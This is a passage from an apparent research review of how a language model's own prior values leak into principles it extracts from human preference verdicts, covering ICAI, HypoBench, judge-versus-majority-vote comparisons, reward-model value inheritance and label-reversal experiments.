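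GPT-3.5-Turbo had followed unflattering principles on the synthetic opposing set, probably because the texts there made the principles easier to apply. It is easy to pick the answer that "provides inaccurate information" when one answer says that Paris is the American capital. A principle from the AlpacaEval lists, such as "lacks depth in analysis", requires a finer judgment between two reasonable answers. A model that relies on its defaults for such judgments will tend to pick the better answer even when the worse one fits the principle.

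A researcher who had tested the lists only with GPT-3.5-Turbo might have concluded that the extraction had failed. Conversely, a capable executor can make a poor list look good. Clifford and colleagues compared two executors on the same principles, a language model that read the whole list and a majority vote of its principles. The two agreed on only 73 per cent of verdicts.

The transfer to Claude makes it less likely that GPT-4o was writing phrases that only it could interpret. With the same constitution, the two Claude models improved by 35 and 23 percentage points, and GPT-4o by 44. Findeis and colleagues take this as a sign that the constitution captures more general concepts. But this is only one constitution, and they chose it for its good results with GPT-4o.

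### Whether the model followed the principles or just did the opposite

High accuracy on reversed verdicts does not prove that each principle on the list is right. In the small test, flipping all of GPT-4o's default choices would have reproduced 72 per cent of the reversed verdicts, more than the 66 per cent GPT-4o reproduced with the extracted constitutions. A model that picked the worse answer every time after reading a few unflattering principles would therefore have scored well.

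Findeis and colleagues found that leaving near-duplicate principles in the process raised accuracy on the reversed verdicts from 66 to 70 per cent. They tentatively suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's defaults can bring out an "opposite persona", so that the model goes against its defaults even in cases the principles do not cover. If so, the accuracy is evidence that the list's overall direction was right, but very weak evidence about its individual principles.

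The printed lists give some reason for caution. Most of the principles extracted from the reversed verdicts describe faults, such as "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic", but the best of these lists also favours an answer that "maintains consistency in classification". Two of the three printed lists from the original verdicts also favour consistency, in naming categories and in formatting classifications. Leakage would produce principles that appear both before and after a reversal. This principle is also vague enough for a model to interpret it in whichever way fits. But the runs may have used different random samples of pairs, and the winning answer might really have been more consistent in a few cases in each sample.

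Another experiment compares the two halves of HH-RLHF instead of reversing verdicts. One half favours the more helpful response and the other the less harmful one. Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to extract constitutions from 100 verdicts in each half and tested them on 1,000 new verdicts. Each kind of constitution beat the model's defaults on its own half but did not seem to work well on the other. Every harmlessness list contained principles against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness lists often concerned tone and engagement, so GPT-4o-mini did not return one standard list of assistant values for both halves. However, the conversations also differed between the halves, and conversations designed to provoke harmful replies naturally suggest principles about harm.

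### Principles from a published constitution

In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) tested ICAI and two revised versions against five principles from the original Constitutional AI paper. They took 150 pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and kept the rejected answer in each. GPT-4o then rewrote that answer to follow one of the five principles, and the rewritten version became the preferred answer. They used 100 pairs for extraction and 50 for testing.

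The first revision prompts the extractor for more general principles and picks the most central one from each cluster instead of a random one. The second also groups similar comparisons before extraction, so the extractor reads three at a time. The control was a fixed list of unrelated principles, such as preferring cats over dogs. A language model also rated each list's similarity to the five true principles from 1 to 10.

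| List | New verdicts reproduced | Similarity to the true principles |
|---|---|---|
| Original ICAI | 92% | 5.0 |
| First revision | 94% | 5.0 |
| Second revision | 93% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated list | 62.5% | 2.2 |
| The true principles themselves | not reported | 5.8 |

All three methods recovered much of what was in the verdicts. With only 50 test pairs, the differences between their accuracy scores mean little. The similarity scale is crude, as Henneking and Beger acknowledge, since the true list scored only 5.8 when compared with itself.

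These results provide little evidence about leakage, because principles written to make an assistant harmless are already close to the extractor's defaults. The task was also easier because GPT-4o had rewritten every preferred answer and none of the rejected ones, so any principle that described GPT-4o's usual style would have predicted the verdicts well.

The unrelated list is more informative. It is about cats and colours and contains nothing about harm, yet a model using it reproduced 62.5 per cent of the verdicts, despite instructions not to use its own judgment. Henneking and Beger suspect that the model tended to avoid harmful answers. On 500 unaltered HH-RLHF verdicts, the unrelated list reached 56.6 per cent and the ICAI constitution 60.7 per cent, so the unrelated list achieved more than half of ICAI's margin over chance. On another collection, UltraFeedback, the unrelated list scored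 47 per cent, slightly below chance, and ICAI scored 71. How much an executor's defaults add evidently depends on the data, and an unrelated control list is an easy way to measure it.

Henneking and Beger also observed that ICAI's extractor often wrote principles that were too narrow. One was to choose the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce, so the extractor was not simply repeating platitudes. To address the narrowness, they asked for more general principles. This is sensible for prediction but could make leakage worse, since "be helpful" and "avoid harm" are themselves very general.

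### Why reversal is an easy test

A complete reversal is extremely easy to detect. GPT-4o by default agrees with about 73 per cent of the original AlpacaEval verdicts and so disagrees with about 73 per cent of the reversed ones. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner starts with even odds on whether somebody has reversed the verdicts, and treats each verdict as independent evidence. Every disagreement with the default multiplies the odds of a reversal by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and every agreement divides them by the same amount. A typical sample of 65 reversed verdicts has about 47 disagreements and 18 agreements, which gives

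$$2.7^{\,47-18}=2.7^{29}\approx 3\times10^{12}$$

The odds are about three trillion to one. Even a reasoner that gave the evidence only a fifth of its proper weight would reach about 300 to 1. ICAI's extractor does not calculate these odds, because it processes one pair at a time, but the later votes combine the evidence across pairs, so only a very strong default could survive.

Findeis and colleagues expect most practical uses to fall between the extremes of raters who agree with the model and raters who reverse its verdicts. A rater might share nearly all of the model's values but put promises above avoiding harm. Only verdicts on cases where those two principles conflict would reveal this difference. If one verdict in a hundred involves such a conflict, a sample of 65 will contain none about half the time. An extractor could pass every test above and still report "avoid harm" for this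 rater.

The models are also old. Findeis and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and the Claude 3 family, and Findeis's thesis, published in August 2026, repeats the experiments with the same models. GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo suggests that newer models might apply opposed principles even better, but we can't infer from it whether they would propose the right principle when the difference is subtle.

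A harder test could use the promise stories. Researchers would write a few hundred cases in which breaking a promise usually hurts somebody, and base every verdict on "keep promises". They would vary the number of cases like Gita's, where the broken promise hurts no one, then repeat the test with verdicts based on "avoid harm". If the extractor needed many more cases like Gita's to report "keep promises" than to report "avoid harm", the difference would measure how strongly its prior favours avoiding harm.

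## Tests that withhold or reverse the examples

A direct test for leakage is to run the extractor without verdicts. If the principles it writes are as good as those it writes with verdicts, it probably didn't need the verdicts. Liu, Yu and He ran this comparison on five practical tasks. None of the tasks is about morality, but the results are the best evidence so far that a model's prior can determine what it extracts.

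### Five tasks with and without examples

In the three text tasks, the model had to find what makes an online comment unhealthy for a conversation, what makes a Reddit joke funny, and what shows that a hotel review came from a real guest. The other two tasks used images. One concerned signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the other concerned pictures that lead a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) to misreport whether an object is present. Each task had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so guessing would be right half the time.

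For each task, the extractor wrote five principles, which Liu, Yu and He call hypotheses. An applying model then used one principle at a time to classify new cases. They compared three ways of writing the principles:

- **Plain prompting** asks once, with a description of the task and either 30 labelled examples or none.
- **Iterative refinement** scores the principles on a separate set of labelled cases, shows the extractor the best five with their scores, and asks for better ones. It does this three times.
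- **HypoGeniC** writes new principles from cases that the current ones get wrong. It had 50 examples to work with.

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the five tasks.

| Method | Best principle, no examples | Best principle, examples | Average principle, no examples | Average principle, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 68.62% | 68.56% | 62.12% | 62.72% |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38% | 70.20% | 66.76% | 66.68% |
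| HypoGeniC | 68.66% | 67.18% | 63.76% | 63.04% |

Examples made almost no difference, and where the gap was largest, the runs without them scored higher. The other two models, tested only with plain prompting, gave similar results. Qwen2-VL's best principle scored 64.98 per cent without examples and 63.80 with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 64.4 without examples and 64.1 with them, but on only four tasks, because safety restrictions blocked its answers on the fifth.

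In the second and third methods, the extractor saw no labelled cases but still got feedback from them, because it was shown how its principles ranked on them. With no examples in the prompt, refinement using this feedback raised GPT-4o's average principle by 4.6 points over plain prompting. Liu, Yu and He conclude that data still helps to select principles, though not to generate them. ICAI also separates proposing principles from testing them. The purest test of the examples' effect is therefore the average principle under plain prompting, where examples added 0.6 points.

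The applying model's judgment could also have hidden a real difference between the principles, because its prompt named the task, for instance by asking whether a comment was unhealthy. To check for this, Liu, Yu and He removed the task from the prompt and asked only whether the text or image matched the pattern. The best principle then averaged 66.9 per cent without examples and 66.0 with them. The differences were larger on some individual tasks. Examples raised the best X-ray principle's score from 75.6 to 80.8 per cent and lowered that of the best principle about misreported objects from 63.1 to 57.5. Liu, Yu and He give no spread between runs for this check, so these differences may be due to chance.

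The principles were sometimes nearly identical with and without examples. Liu, Yu and He print one randomly chosen principle per task from each condition. For hotel reviews, both begin "Truthful reviews often mention both positive and negative aspects of the stay" and then mention a balanced perspective. Balance sounds like a chatbot's default, though it may also be a real sign of an honest review. For unhealthy comments, both mention personal attacks. But for jokes, GPT-4o named surprise punchlines when it saw no examples and wordplay when it did.

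Nine people also compared pairs of principles for the three text tasks and slightly preferred the ones written without examples. They saw only a few sample cases, so they were probably judging how convincing a principle sounded more than how well it fitted the data.

### Reversed and random labels

Liu, Yu and He then reversed the labels on the examples, so that unhealthy comments were marked healthy and vice versa, and scored the resulting principles against the true labels. The accuracy of the best principle fell from 68.56 to 65.15 per cent, and the average accuracy fell from 62.72 to 59.96 per cent. If GPT-4o had followed the reversed labels as well as it could, it would have written roughly opposite principles, and the accuracy of the best one would have fallen to about 31 per cent.

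Those examples came in two groups, positive and negative. When each example had its own label, reversing the labels had even less effect, lowering the best principle's accuracy from 67.88 to 67.49 per cent. With random labels, or with examples from only one group, accuracy also stayed mostly within three percentage points of the runs without examples.

Hotel reviews were the main exception. With grouped examples, reversing the labels lowered accuracy on the reviews by about 4.5 points and changed nearly half of the applying model's predictions when that model used several principles together. Without examples, GPT-4o's principles for this task had averaged only 57 per cent accuracy, so its prior may have been weak enough for the labels to influence.

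In a smaller experiment, Liu, Yu and He gave the model six texts as examples of positive sentiment, though some were actually negative. They asked it to write a principle and list the examples that supported it. Over 50 repetitions, the model consistently left the negative texts off its list, even when five of the six were negative. An extractor that handled moral verdicts this way would treat a rater's unusual verdicts as mistakes.

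This seems to conflict with ICAI, where GPT-4o extracted unflattering principles from reversed verdicts on chatbot answers. ICAI's later votes may explain part of the difference, and the wording of the prompts may explain more. Liu, Yu and He asked for signs that a comment is unhealthy. The model learned what "unhealthy" means in training, so a friendly comment with that label looks like an error. ICAI's prompt includes only which text a rater chose, and raters can choose the worse text, so a reversed verdict need not look like an error.

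Moral verdicts could resemble either case. An extractor prompted to say what makes acts wrong may answer from general knowledge. If it is prompted to say what a particular rater condemned, the verdict on Gita, who broke a promise to her dead father, is a fact about that rater and harder for the extractor to dismiss. Nobody seems to have compared the two wordings.

### Do examples matter more for matters of taste?

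Jokes were a partial exception to the main result. Under iterative refinement, GPT-4o's best principle scored 67.0 per cent without examples and 69.8 per cent with them. Examples might teach a model more about jokes than about pneumonia in X-rays, because textbooks describe the signs of pneumonia, while what is funny depends on the group of readers.

The evidence for this is weak. The test set had 308 jokes, so the gain is about nine jokes. Examples also helped with jokes under plain prompting (64.1 to 65.8 per cent) and for Gemini (62.7 to 65.9), but they hurt under HypoGeniC (64.4 to 62.2) and for Qwen2-VL (63.6 to 62.4).

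The labels in the unhealthy-comments task also record people's opinions. Averaged over the three methods, examples raised the average score of GPT-4o's principles by 0.8 points on the two opinion tasks and lowered it by 0.7 on the three factual tasks. The direction fits the idea, but differences this small could easily be noise.

Moral verdicts probably include both kinds. A model trained on a great deal of moral opinion can predict without any examples that most people condemn Farid for revealing a colleague's illness. It is much less likely to predict correctly whether these raters think a promise to the dead still binds. If the examples matter, they should matter most on cases where people disagree, so a test of mostly easy cases would hide the effect.

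### Benchmarks with known rules

A larger study, *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different Liu), found examples far more useful. It tested four models on seven real tasks. These included hotel reviews again, along with predicting which of two tweets gets more retweets and which of two headlines gets more clicks. The table shows accuracy on cases from a different source or period than the examples.

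| Model | No principles | Principles written without examples | Plain prompting with examples | HypoGeniC with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | 62.4% | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 60.1% | 63.4% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.9% | 62.8% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 62.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% | 70.0% |

On average across the models, principles written without examples did no better than no principles. HypoGeniC with examples beat them by 7 to 14 points.

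Some of this gap comes from selection. In the runs without examples, HypoBench used no labels, whereas Liu, Yu and He still ranked principles on labelled cases in two of the three methods. HypoBench also gave HypoGeniC 200 examples instead of 50 and let it keep 20 principles instead of five. These differences don't explain why Qwen gained 11 points from examples under plain prompting. The tasks probably explain that gain, since a model is less able to predict without examples which tweet a crowd will share. Liu, Yu and He limit their claim to tasks on which models have had plenty of relevant training.

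HypoBench also has artificial tasks with rules that the researchers chose, so a principle's topic can be scored separately from its content. One score is the share of relevant features that the extractor mentions, such as maths grades in a task about college admissions. Another, from 0 to 1, measures how correctly it describes the effects of the features it found. Without data, GPT-4o-mini could often guess which features mattered but was worse at describing their effects. It mentioned 71 per cent of the relevant features, but its descriptions scored only 0.27. With HypoGeniC and examples, the figures were 95 per cent and 0.48. Language models had written many of the features, which may have made them easier to guess.

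Lists of moral principles should be read with caution, because an extractor could correctly predict that raters care about promises, harm and fairness without being able to predict which of these they put first.

For the admissions task, the researchers also inverted the rules, so that students with an F in maths were admitted. Every model except GPT-4o-mini still recovered inverted rules that involved few features and at most two conditions. With more complex inverted rules, all four models struggled, and their average discovery rate (the two scores multiplied together) fell below 15 per cent. Complexity explains part of this, since even on ordinary rules four conditions deep the best model reached only 38.8 per cent. But Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that priors matter most when the task is hard, which fits the earlier concern about raters who differ from the model only subtly.

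Models also do well on simple rules when they have no useful prior. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) set its problems in fictional worlds, where models inferred single general rules with high accuracy as long as the structure was shallow.

A stronger model improved the choice of features more than the descriptions of their effects. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was tested on a selection of HypoBench's artificial tasks with the whole training set in its prompt. Its output mentioned 99 per cent of the relevant features, but its descriptions of their effects scored 0.52 on average, with perfect scores on two simple tasks and about 0.25 on the hardest.

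Liu, Yu and He's paper appeared at EMNLP, a language-technology conference, in November 2025, but nobody seems to have repeated their experiment with 2026 models. Results on related tasks are mixed. According to *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models that learn only from examples in the prompt still struggle badly with reversed labels. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can help newer models overcome what they learned in training. Both papers tested the models' answers, not the rules the models could state.

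*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces better test material, a benchmark that hides known mechanisms in realistic data. Some are Simpson's reversals, in which a trend across the whole dataset reverses within each subgroup. An extractor that relied on the overall trend, or on its own prior, would get the direction wrong.

### Is an accurate prior harmless?

One could accept all these results and see no problem. On this view, if a principle written without examples predicts verdicts as well as one written with them, the model's prior is good and ignoring it would waste knowledge. Radiologists, similarly, are expected to know the signs of pneumonia before they see a patient's X-rays.

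*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) builds on this view, treating a model's implicit beliefs as a sensible guide to which hypotheses deserve testing. One HypoBench task was to predict daily sunlight at sea, which rises with clearer water and fewer clouds. GPT-4o-mini's principles had a smaller error when it relied on its prior and wrote them from the task description alone (0.306) than when plain prompting added examples (0.448). Two methods that revised their principles against the data had even smaller errors.

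The defence works for sunlight and X-rays because the truth of a principle about them doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. An extracted moral principle, however, is a claim about particular people. Suppose two groups each judge the same 100 broken promises, 95 of which hurt somebody. The first group follows "avoid harm" and condemns only those 95, while the second follows "keep promises" and condemns all 100. An extractor that writes "avoid harm" for both groups without reading any verdicts will predict 97.5 per cent of them correctly. But it will miss the only difference between the groups, which is what an audit of their values should find.

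Even in science, researchers don't always accept a correct answer that a model recalls from memory. *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems about discovering equations, was built because models might have memorised the famous equations in earlier tests.

Part of the defence still holds, because checking "avoid harm" against the five harmless breaches would show which group it describes. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), which is about models of simple game-like environments, relies on this kind of check, using data to evaluate and correct the language model's proposals.

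For moral principles, the correction depends on having enough harmless breaches in the collection and on an applying model that follows each principle even where its own verdict would differ. In *From Reasoning to Learning*, a survey of research on rule discovery, He and Chen (2025) report that language models often fail to apply unfamiliar or counterfactual rules consistently, and warn that this can lead to retaining a false hypothesis or eliminating a true one. If the applying model fails to condemn Gita when prompted with the principle "keep promises", the test will count that principle as wrong about the second group, and "avoid harm" will look better than it is.

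## Tests that swap one extractor for another

Another test for leakage keeps the verdicts fixed and changes the language model. If two extractors produce different principles from the same verdicts, something other than the verdicts must have influenced at least one list.

Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI with six models on three collections of verdicts about chatbot answers (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM). Four of the models were from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano), and the others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. In each run, one model proposed 400 principles, clustering reduced them to 100, and the same model used each principle to vote on the training comparisons. The researchers then kept the 30 principles that together gave the most accurate majority vote. Each swap therefore changed both the extractor and the model applying the principles,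 and either change could have altered the final list.

### Two constitutions for PRISM

The constitution from DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7 per cent of 400 unseen PRISM verdicts and the one from GPT-4o-mini reproduced 66.0 per cent, a difference of a single verdict, but their contents were quite different. DeepSeek's list leaned toward relationships and storytelling, with principles such as "expresses understanding of the user's concern" and "fully embodies the character's traits". GPT-4o-mini's list leaned toward practical advice and managing the conversation, including preferences for "more detailed cleaning steps" and "practical cashflow management advice".

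Clifford and colleagues chose this pair because the accuracies were so close, and they compared the lists by reading them rather than measuring their similarity. The pair shows that equally accurate constitutions can differ, but not how often they do. The contrast is also imperfect, since DeepSeek's list has a principle about meal descriptions and GPT-4o-mini's has one about the needs of individual couples.

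The difference may not come from the models' values. Neither list reads like a set of assistant defaults, and a principle about cashflow almost certainly came from a particular conversation. Most of the principles were narrow. Half of those on DeepSeek's list applied to no more than about 2.3 per cent of the training comparisons, and half of those on GPT-4o-mini's to no more than about 6.7 per cent. A collection of 800 comparisons could contain hundreds of patterns that small, so two runs might keep different ones largely by chance. ICAI adds more chance by picking a principle at random from each cluster. Comparing two lists from the same model would show how much of the difference is due to chance, but Clifford and colleagues do not report doing this.

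The close match in accuracy also depends on a language model reading the whole constitution and choosing an answer. When a majority vote of the principles decided instead, DeepSeek's list reproduced 65.2 per cent of the verdicts and GPT-4o-mini's reproduced 60.8 per cent, a gap of about 18 verdicts.

### Agreement on what a principle favours

In another test, Clifford and colleagues kept the wording of the principles fixed and changed only the applying model. They took ten principles from each of the six extractors and had all six models vote with them. When two models both treated a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2 per cent of the time. A single model run repeatedly agreed with itself 80.5 per cent of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0 per cent for the comparison between models, but its tables assign that figure to principles from ICAI+, a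 refined version of the method.)

A single model gave conflicting answers in 19.5 per cent of cases, although the researchers had set its sampling randomness to zero. Swapping the model raised the disagreement to 27.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for two coin tosses. The swap accounts for about eight percentage points, and the rest is instability that was already there.

Much of the extra disagreement involves the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano. The five pairs that include it agreed 66 per cent of the time on average, and the other ten pairs agreed 75 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which come from three different companies, agreed with one another 78 to 80 per cent of the time, nearly as often as one model agrees with itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which come from the same company, agreed only 74 per cent of the time. The margins of error for individual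 pairs are wide, but a model's ability seems to matter more than who trained it. GPT-3.5-Turbo's trouble with reversed verdicts also suggested this.

Tests on principles about chatbot answers may also understate how much a model's default values leak into moral principles, because models have less room to disagree about whether an answer uses bullet points than about whether embarrassment counts as harm.

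### Why a judge beats a majority vote

Across the 18 combinations of model and collection, a language-model judge that read the whole constitution reproduced an average of 64.5 per cent of unseen verdicts, while a majority vote of the same principles reproduced 60.7 per cent. Clifford and colleagues attribute some of the judge's accuracy to the judge itself rather than to the constitution, because a judge can also draw on its own preferences, while the majority rule can only count votes.

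Narrow principles leave many cases in which a judge can fall back on its own preferences. When no principle applies, or the votes tie, the majority rule picks whichever answer comes first and is right about half the time. If a judge's own preferences matched the raters' in 65 per cent of these cases, it would score 15 points higher on them than the majority rule. That would explain the whole difference of 3.8 points if these cases made up a quarter of the collection. Clifford and colleagues do not report how common such cases were.

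The results for PRISM show how much the advantage varies between models.

| Model | Judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69.3% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.3% | 65.2% |

GPT-5.4-nano had the least accurate majority vote of the six, yet it did better than GPT-4o as a judge. It may follow a whole constitution better than single principles. More likely, much of its performance as a judge came from its general sense of what makes a good answer.

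Some of the judge's advantage probably comes from overfitting by the majority vote. The researchers picked the 30 principles to make the majority vote accurate on the training verdicts, where it scored 69.5 per cent to the judge's 66.4. On unseen verdicts, its accuracy fell by almost nine points, while the judge's fell by two. In a related comparison, the researchers instead picked principles by their individual records, and the judge's lead on unseen verdicts shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4.

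Running the judge without a constitution would directly measure the judge's own contribution to accuracy, but Clifford and colleagues include no such test. In the earlier ICAI experiments on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o matched more verdicts without a constitution than with one, so a judge relying on its own preferences can reach accuracies this high.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested what judges do when the stated criteria leave the winner open. In a typical case, one answer was complete but long and the other was short but incomplete, and the prompt did not rank completeness against brevity. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 such trials, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off it had made. When the prompt required it to withhold a verdict in these cases, it never picked a winner.

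However, a judge can also add something other than a value, such as a tendency to count criteria. Pan and colleagues gave six smaller models only the exact result on each criterion, without the answers, and told them not to decide by counting criteria. The models still picked winners in 9 to 81 per cent of the conflicts. Whenever a model stuck with the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, that answer had won on more criteria. A judge that behaves this way is taking a majority vote, so it could not do better than one. Because the models had no text to read, their other preferences had little opportunity to affect their choices.

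Judges also differ in how closely they follow the criteria they are given. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' scores on separate criteria explained 74 per cent of the variance in their overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The unexplained variance includes random variation as well as unstated preferences, so it is an upper limit on what a judge's own values contribute.

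### Reward models that start from different language models

Reward models, which supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, are a parallel case with far more verdicts. Developers usually make a reward model by training a copy of a language model on raters' verdicts. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the original model's values survive this training.

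One study tested ten leading public reward models, four based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. It used 54 prompts, half of them like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing. For each prompt, it ranked possible one-word answers by the score each reward model gave them. It used a dictionary from psychology to sort the words into agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family").

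When ranking words for "the greatest thing," the Llama-based models placed agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing," as it should if the rankings reflect values. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect. Among their ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency.

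A second dictionary covered five moral themes. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher than Llama-based models did when asked for the greatest thing, and lower when asked for the worst. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity are harder to interpret because the same model family ranked those words higher for both kinds of prompt, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a value. If the difference on care also appeared in principle extraction, a Gemma-based extractor might be more likely than a Llama-based one to report "avoid harm" for the six promise stories, but nobody seems to have tested this.

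The public reward models also differed in their training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical verdicts and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 verdicts from the Skywork collection, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. On a separate collection, they varied the number of verdicts from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that more verdicts reduced the gap, with roughly 100,000 needed to mitigate it.

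Even that many verdicts did not always remove the difference. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 leaned further toward communion than the Gemma one, and after about 100,000 verdicts it still differed from both of the others. Two public models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also still differed widely after more than 630,000 verdicts, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve abilities of the original language model.

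These numbers are far larger than the 65 comparisons Findeis and colleagues used for each AlpacaEval constitution, but the tasks differ. Verdicts on chatbot answers contain very little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom. The reward models kept their inherited preference on a question the verdicts hardly addressed, and an extractor might do the same with the six promise stories. An extractor that reads verdicts directly addressing the question could behave quite differently.

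### Pretraining or post-training

Christian and colleagues trained their reward models from post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so the difference could have arisen during post-training. To trace it further back, the researchers compared the probabilities the language models gave to 82 nouns about agency and communion. They found the same split in the post-trained models and in versions that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on a large amount of text. Some leakage may therefore begin in pretraining, and the sharpening of preferences by feedback explains only part of a model's prior.

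Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found something similar for politeness. They studied how models balance giving accurate information against sparing somebody's feelings, for instance when commenting on a bad cake. They trained every combination of two starting models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. The starting model seemed to affect the final balance more than the dataset or the method. However, both starting models had already been through some post-training, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of that earlier post-training from those of pretraining.

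Some of the default values that survive later feedback may come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that training on two popular preference datasets barely changed the stances models had acquired during supervised fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning can also remove a value. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings by training them on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans. A second round of supervised training on a roughly even mix removed the leaning from every copy. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, changed the copies little when the mix was even. The test questions were reworded training questions, so the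 result applies to values that developers deliberately target. The lean toward agency or communion may persist partly because ordinary feedback data contains little that bears on it.

### Defaults that a swap cannot reveal

Bayes' rule shows why swapping extractors can miss leakage. Suppose extractors 1 and 2 give the evidence the same weight *w*. Let *L* be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "avoid harm" and "keep promises", and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the logarithms of the extractors' prior odds. The difference between their final log odds is

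$$(b_1+wL)-(b_2+wL)=b_1-b_2$$

Comparing two extractors on the same verdicts cancels out the effect of the verdicts, along with any preference the extractors share. If one starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of "avoid harm" and the other with 40 to 1, both will probably report "avoid harm" for the six promise stories. Their agreement would look reassuring, even though nothing in the stories favours that principle. An extractor that started with odds in favour of "keep promises" would expose the problem, but a researcher may not have one.

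Disagreement between extractors is also ambiguous. Two extractors with identical priors can still disagree if they weight the evidence differently, which adds the term (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*L* to the difference between them. When the priors do differ, the swap does not show which extractor is closer to the raters.

Comparing the two families of reward models shows that Llama-based models favor agency words more. But both families had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, and the comparison cannot show whether that shared preference came from the raters or from similar pretraining text.

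Similar models may share many such preferences. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found average similarities of 71 to 82 per cent between different models' answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question, so the figures probably overstate how much the models have in common.

Human scores can reveal an error that swapping extractors would miss. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with people who had graded the same texts. Where a grade seemed to depend on conventions outside the text, such as what is normal in essays by language learners, every language-model judge graded lower than the human raters. Replacing one judge with another would therefore not have changed the direction of the error. The cause could be shared training,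 a literal reading of the criteria, or a reluctance to give top grades, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

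## What post-training does to a model's response to examples

A strong default value does little harm if a model abandons it when the examples in its prompt support a different one. To learn whether post-training weakens this ability, it is more informative to compare versions of the same model before and after a stage of post-training than to swap one company's extractor for another's. Models from different companies differ in too many other ways for a swap to isolate the effect of post-training.

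### Labels that contradict their meaning

Reversing the labels on examples tests whether a model learns from them or relies on what the words mean. The prompt contains film reviews in which the positive ones are labelled "negative" and vice versa, followed by a new review to label. A model that learns from the examples will call a glowing review "negative" instead of "positive".

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran this test on six tasks with two labels each, using 16 examples per label. They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50 per cent meant a model was following the reversed examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 per cent with correct examples and 22.5 per cent with reversed ones, so more than three-quarters of its answers matched the reversed labels. The GPT-3 models' accuracy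 fell only to about chance.

To isolate the effect of post-training, one study compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions). When every label in the examples was reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, but no version of Flan-PaLM fell below chance.

Instruction tuning did not damage learning from examples in general. When the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM did better than the smallest PaLM by 9.6 percentage points. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning made models better at learning new labels, but improved their use of words' ordinary meanings more. Moral verdicts usually contain loaded words such as "wrong", so an extractor's task may be closer to the case with "positive" and "negative" labels than to the one with "foo" and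 "bar".

The results for text-davinci-002 complicate this, because OpenAI had also trained that model to follow instructions, yet it followed reversed labels better than PaLM did. Wei and colleagues did not compare text-davinci-002 directly with GPT-3 because they could not tell what else differed between the two.

Two months later, Wei, Hou and colleagues tried to restore what instruction tuning had weakened (*Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, 2023). They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts from 22 datasets, replacing the usual labels with arbitrary symbols and leaving out the instructions, so the model could work out each task only from its examples. None of the training prompts had reversed labels.

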